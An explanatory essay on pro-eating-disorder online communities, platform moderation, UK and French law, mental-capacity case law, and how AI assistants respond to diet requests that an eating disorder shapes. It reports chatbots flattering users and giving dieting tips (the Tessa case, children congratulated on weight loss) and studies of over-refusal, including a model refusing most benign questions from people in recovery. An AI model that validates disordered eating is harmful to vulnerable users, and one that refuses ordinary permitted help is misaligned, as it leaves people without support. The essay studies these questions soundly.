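# What moderating pro-eating-disorder content teaches about requests driven by illness

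## Eating disorders, pro-ana communities and the platforms' rules

Eating disorders are mental illnesses involving eating, weight and body image. Some people who have one do not want to recover, or do not want to at the moment, and look online for ways to keep the disorder going. Since at least 2001, internet companies have had to decide what to do about the pages where these people meet and trade advice. Companies that build AI assistants now face a related decision, because a user can ask an assistant to write a diet plan instead of going to a forum.

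### The illnesses and their dangers

A person with anorexia nervosa maintains a very low body weight and fears gaining weight. A person with bulimia nervosa repeatedly binges (eats a large quantity of food at one time) and then purges (tries to undo the eating). Binge eating disorder involves bingeing without regular purging. Anorexia affects about 1 per cent of young women and bulimia about 2 per cent, with smaller numbers of men, according to Digitale (2010), in *First large-scale analysis of pro-eating disorder websites conducted by Stanford/Hopkins researchers*. Disordered eating is a wider term for harmful eating, dieting or exercise habits that may fall short of a diagnosis.

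Anorexia has one of the highest death rates of any psychiatric disorder. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, gathered 30 studies of 33,176 patients. They pooled the 22 that allowed a comparison with people of the same age and sex, and found that patients died at 5.06 times the expected rate (95% confidence interval 3.47 to 7.38). Suicide accounted for 21% of the deaths and heart problems for 19%. Most of the studies followed patients at specialist clinics, who are probably sicker than average, and the review left out studies in which nobody died. The death rate for everyone with the diagnosis may therefore be lower.

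Family doctors' records give a lower but still serious figure. Jeffery, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*, compared 12,129 people in England who had an eating disorder on their record with 46,606 similar people who did not. Those with an eating disorder died at about twice the rate of those without (hazard ratio 2.15, 95% confidence interval 1.73 to 2.67), and those with anorexia at more than three times the rate (3.49, 2.43 to 5.01). The result for bulimia is less certain, because the main analysis found no clear excess (1.20, 0.84 to 2.08) but an analysis of a larger sample of 167,630 people did (1.42, 1.05 to 1.91). Men rarely receive these diagnoses, but their ratio was much higher (4.60, 2.74 to 7.73) than women's (1.85, 1.45 to 2.35), perhaps because doctors diagnose men late.

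The most common diagnosis in those English records was "eating disorder not otherwise specified", which doctors had given to 29.2% of the patients, compared with 20.8% for anorexia. Many people with a dangerous eating disorder do not match the public picture of one.

### Why people ask for help with the illness

Clinicians call a symptom ego-syntonic when the person experiences it as part of who they are and what they want. The symptoms of anorexia are often ego-syntonic, whereas people with obsessive-compulsive disorder usually experience their obsessions as alien and unwelcome. *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* gives the example of a person who prizes discipline and takes severe restriction as evidence of having it. That person sees the symptom as an achievement that treatment would take away.

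*The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017) reviewed what patients say they get from the illness. In one study, 18 patients each wrote two letters to their anorexia, addressing it first as a friend and then as an enemy. In another, researchers interviewed 18 women with the diagnosis. Patients in both studies said the illness gave them a sense of safety and control, an escape from painful feelings, confidence, and a way to show distress they could not put into words. In the letters to the enemy, patients wrote bitterly that the illness had cheated them, that they had lost friends and prospects because of it, and that thinking about food had exhausted them.

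These perceived benefits get in the way of treatment. When Norwegian researchers asked 36 women what interfered with their wish to recover, 27 named things they valued about being ill. Patients with anorexia rarely seek treatment on their own initiative, and many leave it early. In the studies that Gregertsen and colleagues cite, between 20% and 51% of inpatients and between 23% and 73% of outpatients did so. Among people with symptoms who had never had treatment, *Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms* found ego-syntonic reasons in 11 responses (19.64%). One 17-year-old feared that if she got help, her eating disorder "would be taken away from me". Most people in this untreated group gave other reasons for not getting treatment.

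Some patients reject the term "ego-syntonic". *‘Terminal anorexia’*, an essay from lived experience that criticises a proposed label for long-standing cases, argues that nobody can live in harmony with such a distressing illness and that the term makes a complicated state sound simple. The evidence on ambivalence partly supports the essay. Gregertsen and colleagues describe one participant, recruited through a pro-anorexia website, who spoke of wanting and not wanting to recover in the same sentence. A person in that state may ask for help with the illness calmly and sincerely, but the request may express only part of what they want.

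### Pro-ana communities

Pro-ana content presents anorexia or another eating disorder as a way of life or a goal instead of an illness. In 2001, the Time article *Anorexia Goes High Tech* put the number of websites devoted to it at more than 400. Members post thinspiration, which is images or text intended to motivate someone to become dangerously thin. They also swap advice on losing weight and on hiding the loss from families and doctors. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes how members may compete with one another, ask the group to hold them to a goal, or look for a partner to restrict food with. The same members also offer one another sympathy and a place to talk to people who won't be shocked.

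Some pro-eating-disorder sites also carry information about recovery. Dina Borzekowski of Johns Hopkins University, Rebecka Peebles of Stanford and their colleagues examined 180 pro-eating-disorder sites. According to Digitale's summary of the results, 85% of the sites contained thinspiration and 83% offered suggestions for disordered eating. Yet fewer than 20% portrayed disordered eating as a lifestyle choice, and more than a third had information about recovery. The researchers gave 24% of the sites a high score for likely harm. Peebles said the content varies because visitors want to get better on some days and not on others.

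The word "pro" covers a similar range. Ysabel Gerrard, a media scholar at the University of Sheffield, sets out its uses in *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*. Some people adopt it to reject a medical label or escape stigma, and some to find others like themselves. Gerrard writes that only a minority use it to urge harmful behaviour on others.

In *Disordered Eating in a Digital Age* (2012), Peebles, Wilson and colleagues report a 2006 survey of 1,291 adults recruited through links on pro-ana sites. Of those who answered, 61% (736 of 1,210) had felt extremely or very supported by the sites in the past month, and 61% (747 of 1,220) had largely found a community of people like themselves. But 61% (789 of 1,289) had also learned about weight-loss methods there, and 61% (748 people) had at some time taken up a new weight-loss or purging method after a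 visit. The largest group, 37%, came mainly for motivation to lose weight, while 26% came for support and two people out of 1,211 came for help with recovery.

Of the 1,257 website users who described their own health, 30.95% (389) chose "eating disordered by choice", 25.46% called themselves sick, and 12.65% said they were recovering or trying to recover. Only 12.91% (163 of 1,263) were in treatment.

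How much harm the sites cause is harder to establish. People who had visited daily for a year or more scored worse on a standard questionnaire of eating disorder symptoms (4.89 on a scale that runs to 6) than medium users (4.56) or light users (4.0). But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the sites made people worse or attracted people who were already worse. On average, participants said their eating disorder began at age 14.3 and they first visited a site at 18.9, so the sites did not start most of these illnesses, though they may well have prolonged them. There is some experimental evidence of a direct effect. In a study cited by Peebles and colleagues, participants were in a lower mood and more inclined to see themselves as heavy after 25 minutes on a pro-ana site.

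### The platforms' tools

Platforms can remove a post or an account. In the usual process, which *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) describes, a user flags a post and software checks it against material the company already knows. If nothing matches, a human moderator decides within seconds, following unpublished guidelines. Platforms can also ban a whole group or "quarantine" it, Reddit's term for putting it behind a warning screen and removing it from public feeds.

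When a user searches for a term, the company can return no results, show a notice that the user may scroll past, or redirect the user to a helpline or support service. Search terms and hashtags are attractive targets for moderation because software handles words far more reliably than photographs. A picture of a slender body may be fitness advertising on one account and thinspiration on another, and often only the caption shows which it is.

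Limiting recommendations is a separate matter, since platforms also show people posts they have not searched for. When Gerrard followed the topic of bulimia on Tumblr, the app showed a notice offering support and, directly beneath it, a cheerful message saying that it would automatically deliver the best posts on the subject.

The companies have brought these tools in piecemeal, usually under outside pressure.

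- 2001: The National Association of Anorexia Nervosa and Associated Disorders, an American charity, wrote to Yahoo's chief executive on 26 July asking for the removal of pro-anorexia sites. By 30 July, 21 of an estimated 115 had gone. Yahoo told Time that the letter was not the reason and pointed to its existing terms of service. The Academy for Eating Disorders, in *Pro-Anorexia Websites*, noted that MSN, another host, had not followed.

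- 2012: In February a Huffington Post writer published an exposé of thinspiration blogs on Tumblr. By May, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had all announced measures against content that promotes eating disorders, and had begun to show notices on searches for pro-ana terms. Instagram also blocked the results of some searches. The rules prohibited posts that "glorify", "promote" or "encourage" eating disorders, and, as Gerrard points out, did not clearly define any of those words.

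- 2018: Reddit, which leaves most moderation to the people who run each forum, banned forums that glorified anorexia.

- 2020 to 2025: TikTok restricted advertisements for fasting apps and weight-loss supplements in 2020. In 2021 it began working with the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, and tried to make its feed less repetitive on negative topics, as Engadget's *TikTok now blocks search results for #SkinnyTok* (2025) recounts. By May 2024 its guidelines banned the promotion of disordered eating and dangerous weight loss. In June 2025 it blocked searches for "skinnytok", a tag with more than half a million posts, and redirected users to mental health resources. Tom Quinn of the British charity Beat welcomed the block in BBC News' *TikTok blocks searches for extreme thinness 'skinnytok' hashtag*, but warned that users often find workarounds.

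- 2026: On 6 November the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concluded provisionally that TikTok's recommendations violate the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. A user who lingers on weight-loss videos gets more of them, and the Commission's concerns include the worsening of existing eating disorders. It wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). TikTok may still reply, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

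The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, makes a similar complaint about TikTok in *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, an appeal for legislation. It reports that researchers set up accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, and that by the second hour one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules, some by promoting extreme diets. The figure covers several kinds of harmful content, so it doesn't measure pro-ana content alone.

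X, formerly Twitter, has been less strict. Its policies prohibit content that glorifies self-harm, but it relies heavily on users' reports and automated flags. Lerman and colleagues found that in March 2023 a search for a term common in its pro-ana community still led straight to posts promoting food restriction, with no notice. TikTok blocked the same kind of search and showed a list of mental health resources.

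### A request whose terms come from the illness

Suppose a user gives an AI assistant a target weight below the healthy range for their height and asks for a week of meals with far less food than a body needs. The user adds that they are vegetarian, have little money and dislike long recipes. They don't mention an eating disorder.

The user has fixed each of these details in advance and expects the assistant to work within them. Most are ordinary, and a good meal plan for anyone might respect them, but the target weight and the food limit reflect the illness. If the assistant accepts those two, anything else it does well, such as varying the dishes or keeping the shopping cheap, makes a dangerous plan easier to follow. If it substitutes healthy values, the task becomes routine but is no longer what the user asked for.

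The user may have an eating disorder even if they don't mention a diagnosis. In the survey by Peebles and colleagues, 86.6% (800 of 924) believed they had an eating disorder, but only 39.20% (499 of 1,273) had ever been formally diagnosed. A photograph would not be enough to tell either, since only 24.83% (296 of 1,192) were underweight. The user may also not be ill, and just have a mistaken idea of what a healthy weight is.

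A platform decides whether to keep a page that one person wrote for many readers, whereas the assistant would write the page itself, to one reader's specifications. The assistant can also ask a question and respond to the answer, which a platform cannot do by blocking a search.

There are three positions on how an AI assistant should respond to a request driven by an eating disorder. The first is that it should refuse and give none of the practical content the user wants. The second is that it should answer, because adults may decide for themselves what to eat, even if they decide badly. The third is that it should withhold the harmful details but still engage with the person and respond to whatever lies behind the request.

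## The case for refusing

People who favour refusal think the assistant should not write the meal plan at all, even in a milder form, because eating disorders are so dangerous. They have the second-highest death rate of any mental illness, after opioid-use disorder, according to *Can ChatGPT and TikTok Fads Hurt People Struggling With Eating Disorders*, an interview from CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Wrongly refusing a healthy user wastes some of that user's time, while wrongly helping an ill one may contribute to a death. They conclude that a company should accept many mistaken refusals to avoid one mistaken plan.

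Researchers know much less about how dangerous a chatbot's meal plan is than about how dangerous the illness is. In *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*, Burton quotes Rebecca Raeside, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, who finds that young people often combine a chatbot's answers with other information and may not follow a bad meal plan exactly. Nobody has yet measured how people use these plans in daily life. Supporters of refusal can reply that a company shouldn't wait for that evidence when the possible harm is so serious.

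### Why the user's wish does not settle the matter

An assistant normally helps people by giving them what they ask for. In these requests, the target weight and the food limit come from the illness, but the user may sincerely want both because the symptoms are often ego-syntonic, meaning they feel consistent with the person's own values. Allen Frances, who chaired the DSM-IV task force, and his co-author Beaver make this argument in *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). They say that companies design chatbots to hold users' attention, so the chatbots agree with users rather than confront them. Frances and Beaver think this validation helps with some psychological problems but speeds up an eating disorder. They are especially worried about patients who come to see themselves and a chatbot as allies against everyone else.

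On this view, practical advice can do harm even when it is moderate. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a support chatbot called Tessa. Users found that it gave dieting tips and suggested frequent weight checks. One critic told WYSU (2023), an American public radio station, that such advice might sound harmless to most listeners but "really fuels the eating disorder" in someone who has one. NEDA disabled Tessa indefinitely on 30 May.

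If that critic is right, the assistant can't solve the problem by raising the food limit a little or by planning one day instead of seven. The user would still have a diet to follow, from a source that seemed to approve of dieting.

A warning at the top of the plan would not make it safe either, because a user who wants the diet can skip the warning. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, sent 11,712 invented prompts about food to three AI models. They use "partial refusal" for a reply that warns or hedges but still gives practical content. In a typical case, the model advised the user to see a specialist and then supplied the diet. The researchers think the warning makes such a reply seem more benign than it is.

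Partial refusals were uncommon in these tests, making up at most 7.25% of any model's replies to any type of prompt. The prompts were synthetic, so the study could not show how a real user reacts to a warning. Frances and Beaver cite indirect evidence from an observational study in which 26 patients spent 10 days using a chatbot made for people with eating disorders. Many of its replies were inappropriate or wrong, and none of the patients questioned the mistakes. People who trust a chatbot that much may well follow its diet plan despite a general warning.

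Supporters also think that a company can apply and audit a refusal rule more easily than a policy of case-by-case judgement. Pucci and colleagues, for example, used software to check the full set of replies for refusals, searching for refusal language and words about food. But they needed a clinician who specialises in eating disorders to judge whether replies were safe, and the clinician reviewed only 268. A company with millions of users could check for refusals continuously, but it could not have a specialist read every conversation.

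A count of refusals would show how often an assistant declined, but not whether it declined the right requests. Deciding which requests the rule covers would still take clinical judgement.

### Campaigners, clinicians and researchers

Some of the evidence for refusing comes from campaigners. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested six AI tools in 2023 and found harmful content in 32% to 41% of responses, according to Frances and Beaver.

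Clinicians have taken their concerns to the press. In Eating Recovery Center's *Parents may not know* (2026), psychologists warn that children are using chatbots as a "secret eating disorder coach". Kaitlin Slaven, who works at the company's Baltimore clinic, says a child might tell a chatbot about trying to lose weight, and the chatbot might congratulate the child on the loss and adapt its later replies to the child's goal. In December, *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, 2026), from the American public radio network NPR, reported that the advice could be making people's eating disorders worse. Clinicians are well placed to notice a new habit among patients, but they can't tell from their own practice how common it is, or how many people ask a chatbot about food and come to no harm.

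Frances and Beaver want companies to do the following:

- replace flattery with "reality testing", which means challenging a user's distorted beliefs
- remove toxic material about eating disorders from the training data
- have eating disorder specialists guide the training
- test chatbots extensively before release and report harms afterwards

They expect little from governments and put more hope in lawsuits and public shaming. Until someone builds a safe chatbot for the purpose, they advise patients to avoid AI therapists and companions altogether. These views don't require assistants to always refuse, since an assistant could challenge a user's beliefs about weight and keep talking.

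Pucci and colleagues ask for refusal more directly. They write that models should refuse as the risk in a prompt rises, and they found that none of the three they tested did so consistently. The clinician judged every outright refusal in the sample safe. The models were small, freely downloadable ones released in 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about the leading assistants of late 2026, but the recommendation does not depend on which models they tested.

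### British and French law

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 treats this material as seriously as supporters of refusal do, at least for children. Its category of "primary priority content" covers anything that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" an eating disorder or associated behaviours, along with pornography and material that encourages suicide or self-injury. Online services have had to use age checks to keep children away from such content since 25 July 2025, Computer Weekly reports. The charity Beat, which worked with civil servants and politicians to strengthen the law, argues that pro-eating-disorder content can worsen an existing illness or contribute to a new one in a vulnerable person.

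The British definition's reference to instructions is important for AI assistants. The rules social media companies announced in 2012 covered content that glorified or encouraged eating disorders, and a meal plan might do neither. It could list seven days of cheap vegetarian dishes in a neutral tone and never mention thinness. It would probably still fall under the British definition, because it gives instructions for severe restriction.

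But the Act does not cover every chatbot. Parliament wrote it mainly for services where users share content with one another and services that search the internet. Ofcom, the regulator, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act covers a chatbot if it belongs to a social media service or searches more than one website or database. If it does neither and cannot generate pornography, the Act does not apply. An assistant that looked up recipes online before writing the meal plan could therefore have a legal duty to protect a child from it, while one that wrote the same plan without searching might have none. In June, a minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the Act requires "some AI chatbots" to protect children from harmful content (*Internet*, 2026).

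The gap affects many children. About eight in ten children in the UK now use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

Parliament has since given ministers more power over chatbots. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, and MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) describes it as the way to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the new power does not cover dangerous but legal material that a chatbot can produce. Much pro-ana content is of this kind. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act also allows ministers to keep children below a chosen age off particular services or features, which could include chatbots.

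The government has started to use these powers, but on other dangers first. In June 2026 it announced that it would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content. Its July response to a public consultation, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), promised more action on chatbots and further regulations within a year. The first regulations will deal with social media for under-16s and should take effect in spring 2027, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026). At the start of December 2026, then, some assistants had a duty to protect children from a plan like the one in the example, but the children's duties did not require any assistant to refuse it to an adult.

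Early results from the existing duties are discouraging. At a House of Lords hearing on 3 November, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content after nine months (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). That finding concerns harmful content online in general, but an AI company has much more control over what its own assistant writes.

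In April 2008 France's National Assembly passed a bill to make incitement to extreme thinness a crime, but the Senate never adopted it. The Assembly voted for a similar offence in 2015 as part of a health bill, and the final law left it out. One problem with such an offence is that many of the people who write pro-ana pages are ill themselves and could face prosecution. A duty on AI companies to refuse would not punish anyone for being ill.

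### What the user would receive

Under a firm rule, the assistant in the example would decline to write the menus, recipes or shopping list. It would say that it can't help with a plan at that level and give the user details of an eating disorder helpline. The user's budget and dislike of long recipes would not change its answer.

The rule could depend only on the target weight and the food limit, because these are dangerous for anyone. The assistant would not need to decide whether the user has an eating disorder. Such a rule would change many responses, since in the tests by Pucci and colleagues, all three models usually complied when a prompt set a severe food limit without mentioning an illness.

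The position is less clear about what should happen next. Suppose the user drops both parameters and asks for a week of ordinary vegetarian dinners. A rule about dangerous parameters would allow the assistant to help. But someone persuaded by the Tessa case might want it to keep refusing, since it now has reason to think the user is unwell and even moderate advice could worsen the illness. A rule based on the person rather than the request is harder to audit, because it depends on a judgement about who is ill.

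### Healthy users refused and ill users left alone

Any refusal rule will turn away some people who are not ill, such as a user who has a mistaken idea of a healthy weight, or one whose doctor has prescribed a very restrictive diet for a short period. Supporters of refusal reply that a narrow rule does these people little harm, because the first can ask for a plan with a healthy target and the second can get the details from the doctor. This argument is weaker for wider rules. Pucci and colleagues found language they consider risky, such as talk of restriction, even in replies to ordinary questions about eating well. A company that tried to remove every such risk by refusing would have to turn away a large share of the people who ask about food.

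The more serious objection is that a refusal may leave an ill person without help. In some of the study's prompts, the user said they had anorexia and asked whether they could eat an ordinary food. A person in recovery might ask that hoping to hear yes. One model refused 94.44% of the prompts that combined an illness or a misleading context with an ordinary question. Such a refusal gives no dangerous advice, but it could confirm the person's fear that the food is forbidden.

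Supporters answer that an assistant can refuse and still direct the user to help, as many of the refusals in the study did. How much this helps depends on the service. NEDA had planned for Tessa to replace a telephone helpline that took 70,000 calls a year, so an assistant that sent people to that helpline would have needed an alternative. Supporters can also say that an assistant is not a clinician, and that its first duty to someone it can't treat is to avoid making them worse. But the clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted cautioned that refusal is "not the whole story" and that a reply should balance safety with empathy.

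## The case for answering an adult who asks

Adults may smoke, box, climb dangerous mountains or fast for their religion, and they don't have to convince anyone that the risk is sensible. People who favour answering see a meal plan the same way. If an adult has chosen a very low target weight, they think the assistant can say plainly that the target is dangerous and then write the menus. They argue that the physical risk falls on the person who chose it, and that a company that overrules adults about their own meals may go on to overrule their other personal choices.

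The information is also easy to find. Recipe sites and food packaging carry most of the facts that go into a meal plan, and a user who gets a refusal may go to a pro-ana forum, where the plan would come with thinspiration and competition. This argument works better for facts than for plans. A search returns general pages that the user has to turn into a week of meals, while the assistant would write that week in seconds and a second one on request.

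An assistant cannot diagnose anyone. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on its published rules for its models, that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". In an account of how it tests replies about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic, which makes Claude, likewise describes users' intentions as often ambiguous. An assistant that refuses because it suspects an illness will treat some healthy adults as ill because of one message. A rule based only on dangerous parameters avoids this problem. The same uncertainty about illness also prevents the assistant from knowing whether the user is choosing freely.

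Some people with anorexia complain instead that others stop listening to them. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* (2023) sets out the criticism that assessors presume a patient can't decide because she has anorexia, and never engage with her reasons. If every reason she gives counts as a symptom, nothing she says can change the outcome. Some of the young people interviewed for *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me* (2026) didn't think they had a problem and resisted the idea that their desires were an illness. But others said they had lost any sense of themselves apart from anorexia, and one recalled that "it was all of me". An assistant that did whatever such a person asked might not be listening to the person.

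### What developers and users say

OpenAI gives autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for letting users decide most things. It says it tries to maximise users' freedom within safety limits and imposes fixed rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves a reply that supplies the plan, and counts it as a violation if the assistant opens with ethical questions about tobacco instead. Supporters of answering could argue that an assistant willing to help sell cigarettes to the public should not refuse one adult a diet. However, OpenAI also wants its fixed rules to keep models from contributing to direct physical harm, so the tobacco example doesn't settle what ChatGPT should do with the meal plan.

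In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers under 18 that tightens restrictions on eating disorder content and extends its safety alerts for parents to cover eating disorders. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes this as an admission that the company could protect adults too but chooses not to. Defenders of the adult version can reply that the law already restricts teenagers in many ways that it doesn't restrict adults. This reply depends on OpenAI identifying teenagers correctly, and it doesn't address the needs of an adult whose illness began at 14.

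Anthropic made no such distinction in April 2026, when it added a passage on disordered eating to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the passage tells Claude not to give precise diet guidance to users who show signs of disordered eating.

Programmers online objected to the new passage in Claude's instructions for several reasons. One compared it to the warning labels on ladders, except that Claude can't ignore its instructions the way a person can ignore a label that doesn't apply. Another asked whether Anthropic would add a passage for every kind of bad behaviour. Some feared that Claude would stop telling anyone how many calories are in a plate of pasta, and some complained about paying to process the extra words in every conversation. One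 person saw the passage as a sign that Anthropic wants moral control over everyone.

Others in the discussion replied that the passage applies only when a user shows signs of the problem, and its wording supports that reading. The ladder comparison still holds, because Claude could misread the signs and a healthy user would have no way to overrule it. But a thread of comments from programmers is poor evidence of what users in general want, and even weaker evidence of what people with eating disorders want.

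### The usual test of capacity

Respect for a person's choice is a reason to answer only if the choice really is theirs. Doctors and courts approach this through decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and make a particular decision for oneself. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a test with four parts, which Kong (2014), in *Beyond the Balancing Scales*, lists. The person must be able to:

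- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it
- use and weigh it
- communicate a decision

The Act presumes that people have capacity until someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that they don't. Neither an unwise decision nor a diagnosis is enough to show that a person lacks capacity. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2008) describes general agreement that patients who pass a capacity test should make their own treatment choices, even foolish ones.

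Many people with anorexia pass most of the capacity test. According to *First, do no harm* (2022), they are often good at listing a treatment's risks and benefits and at stating what they want, but they fail to see how the information applies to them. The difficulty may also be confined to food and weight. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) quotes a member of the public who watched a hearing and wondered whether any patient with anorexia could ever pass, given how eloquently this one had argued her case. The reply was that anorexia deeply affects thinking about nutrition and weight but leaves thinking about other matters, such as money, relatively intact.

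Clinicians find that many patients with anorexia have the capacity to make medical decisions. Elzakkers and colleagues studied 70 women with anorexia, all adults, who had been ill for an average of 8.6 years. In the clinicians' judgement, 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The MacCAT-T, a structured interview widely used to assess capacity, put 43 in the first group and 25 in the second. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites these figures against the claim that nobody with anorexia can make medical decisions. The figures are evidence against that claim, unless both methods overlook the same problem.

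### Values that the illness produces

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 diagnosed with anorexia, and eight sets of parents, to find what standard tests of competence might overlook. The patients also took the MacCAT-T and filled in five questionnaires about their symptoms. In the interviews, the researchers found difficulties related to how patients processed their thoughts and to changes in what they valued. They concluded that anorexia may compromise a person's competence to refuse treatment in ways that traditional legal tests do not capture.

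The changes in values are harder for a test to detect. A patient may know that starvation could kill her, remember this and be able to explain it to a doctor, yet care more about being thin than about staying alive. Her refusal of treatment follows logically from what she cares about, so she will pass a test of her reasoning. Tan, Hope and Stewart call such values pathological, meaning that the illness itself produces them. If they are right, anorexia can determine a person's decision by changing what she wants, while her reasoning stays sound. Their study of ten patients is too small to show how often this happens, and it included children, whom the case for answering adults doesn't cover.

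Doctors disagree about whether patients with anorexia can make appropriate decisions. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed doctors who treat eating disorders, using an invented case. In Japan, 23% of 53 doctors believed that patients with anorexia lack this capacity, compared with 32% of 85 in the UK and 35% of 85 in the US. Doctors who believed this put significantly more emphasis on pathological values than those who didn't. A patient's legal freedom may therefore depend partly on which doctor assesses her.

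The main objection is that doctors have no authority to say which values are correct. *The ability to value* (2024) calls this principle value neutrality and points out that finding someone incapable because of what she values violates it. A doctor who can dismiss a wish for thinness might then dismiss a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion or a monk's severe fasting.

Defenders of the idea can reply that a value is pathological if it comes from a mental illness, however strange or ordinary it is. The monk's devotion doesn't come from one, so the value behind his fasting isn't pathological. But a value's source is hard to trace. An intense fear of gaining weight is one of the criteria for diagnosing anorexia, so a doctor would be using the value to identify the illness and then using the illness to discredit the value. And a value that comes from illness isn't always suspect.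 Someone who became more patient with others after a serious depression wouldn't want a doctor to disregard that patience.

Some philosophers ask instead whether a value is authentic, meaning truly the person's own. This test might work for someone who falls ill at 40 and abandons everything they cared about. But anorexia usually begins in the teens, before many people have a settled outlook to compare their current values with. Patients are often unsure themselves. *Rethinking crossover and recovery in eating disorders* (2026) discusses this as "self-illness ambiguity", in which people worry whether a trait is part of their personality or a symptom. It cites research by Tan and colleagues in which some patients experienced the disorder as something alien inside them, while others struggled with the thought of having recovered from it.

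A more promising reply starts from ambivalence. *The ability to value* observes that many patients value thinness very highly but don't want to die or suffer the worst physical effects of starvation. Clinicians in Amsterdam describe a similar struggle in *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* (2022), and cite interviews in which patients were not content with anorexia as a "life choice". Ambivalence lets a doctor doubt a patient's capacity without condemning thinness as a value, because the illness may be keeping her from acting on other wishes of her own. But most people who face a hard decision have conflicting values, as *The ability to value* accepts, so conflict alone can't show that someone lacks capacity. Nor would this reasoning apply to a patient who no longer felt torn. An assistant is also less able than a doctor to notice ambivalence, since it may see only a request for a meal plan.

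### How a judge reasoned about E

The Court of Protection makes decisions for people in England and Wales who lack mental capacity. In 2012 it heard the case of E, a 32-year-old woman who had studied to be a doctor. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others* (2012), a summary by barristers, records that she had severe anorexia, a personality disorder, and dependence on alcohol and prescribed opiates. She was close to death and did not want to be fed. Her parents and the professionals treating her agreed that they had run out of options and should keep her comfortable.

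Mr Justice Peter Jackson first asked whether E had capacity to refuse food. He found that she could understand and retain the information and communicate her decision, but could not weigh the information, because the need to avoid gaining weight had become "the card that trumps all others". Her sedating medication and physical weakness further impaired her capacity.

The judge then considered a written refusal of tube feeding that E had signed the previous October, with legal advice. It met the formal requirements, and the general medical view at the time was that she had capacity to make it. He still set it aside because nobody had formally assessed her capacity, and he wanted a full and reasoned assessment for such an important decision.

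The judge then had to decide what was in E's best interests. Treatment would probably take a year or more and cause her great distress, and it offered about a 20% chance of recovery. He weighed the value of her life against her independence, found them almost equally balanced, and decided that doctors should feed her, by force if necessary.

Kong argues that the judge in effect based his finding on E's diagnosis. He accepted an expert's view that anyone with severe anorexia would lack capacity for this decision, and admitted that this created a "Catch 22", since a patient proves her incapacity by refusing to eat. Kong finds the direct evidence about E weak. Part of it was that she had been smiling and laughing, then cried when someone mentioned weight gain.

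Kong also considers a defence of the judge, that E's illness impaired her executive function, the mental skills people use to plan and control what they do. In a narrow sense, E had these skills, because she reasoned consistently towards her goal. In a broader sense, executive function includes freedom from compulsion, which E lacked. But nearly everyone with severe anorexia lacks it, almost by definition, so the broader test does little more than restate the diagnosis. Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity* describes a later judgment that seems open to the same criticism. Mr Justice Mostyn found that a woman called Beatrice could not weigh the decision, and said there was "nothing to put on the scales objectively in favour of starvation". By that reasoning, nobody who chooses starvation can have weighed the decision properly.

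Other judges have drawn finer distinctions. *Anorexia* (Butler-Cole, Wenban-Smith and Kohn, 2024), a table of English cases, includes a woman who had capacity to decide about drinking alcohol but not about treatment for anorexia, and another who could consent to antibiotics but not make decisions about nutrition. In a 2020 case, the judge separated a patient's own "values or outlook", which she was entitled to bring to the decision, from a fixation that resulted from her illness and overwhelmed her thinking. In the Court of Protection's *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia* (2025), Mrs Justice Arbuthnot wrote that whether people with anorexia have capacity depends on their state of health. Patricia had capacity to conduct her own case at some times in 2023 and lost it when her health got worse. But all four women lacked capacity to decide about treatment for anorexia. They were extremely ill,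 so their cases are weak evidence about most people with an eating disorder.

### Stopping a person and declining to help

In E's case, the judge had to decide whether doctors could restrain or sedate her in order to feed her, and he found the decision very close even though she lacked capacity. Someone who agrees with Kong has a good argument that the doctors should have left E alone, but it doesn't follow that anyone had a duty to help her eat less.

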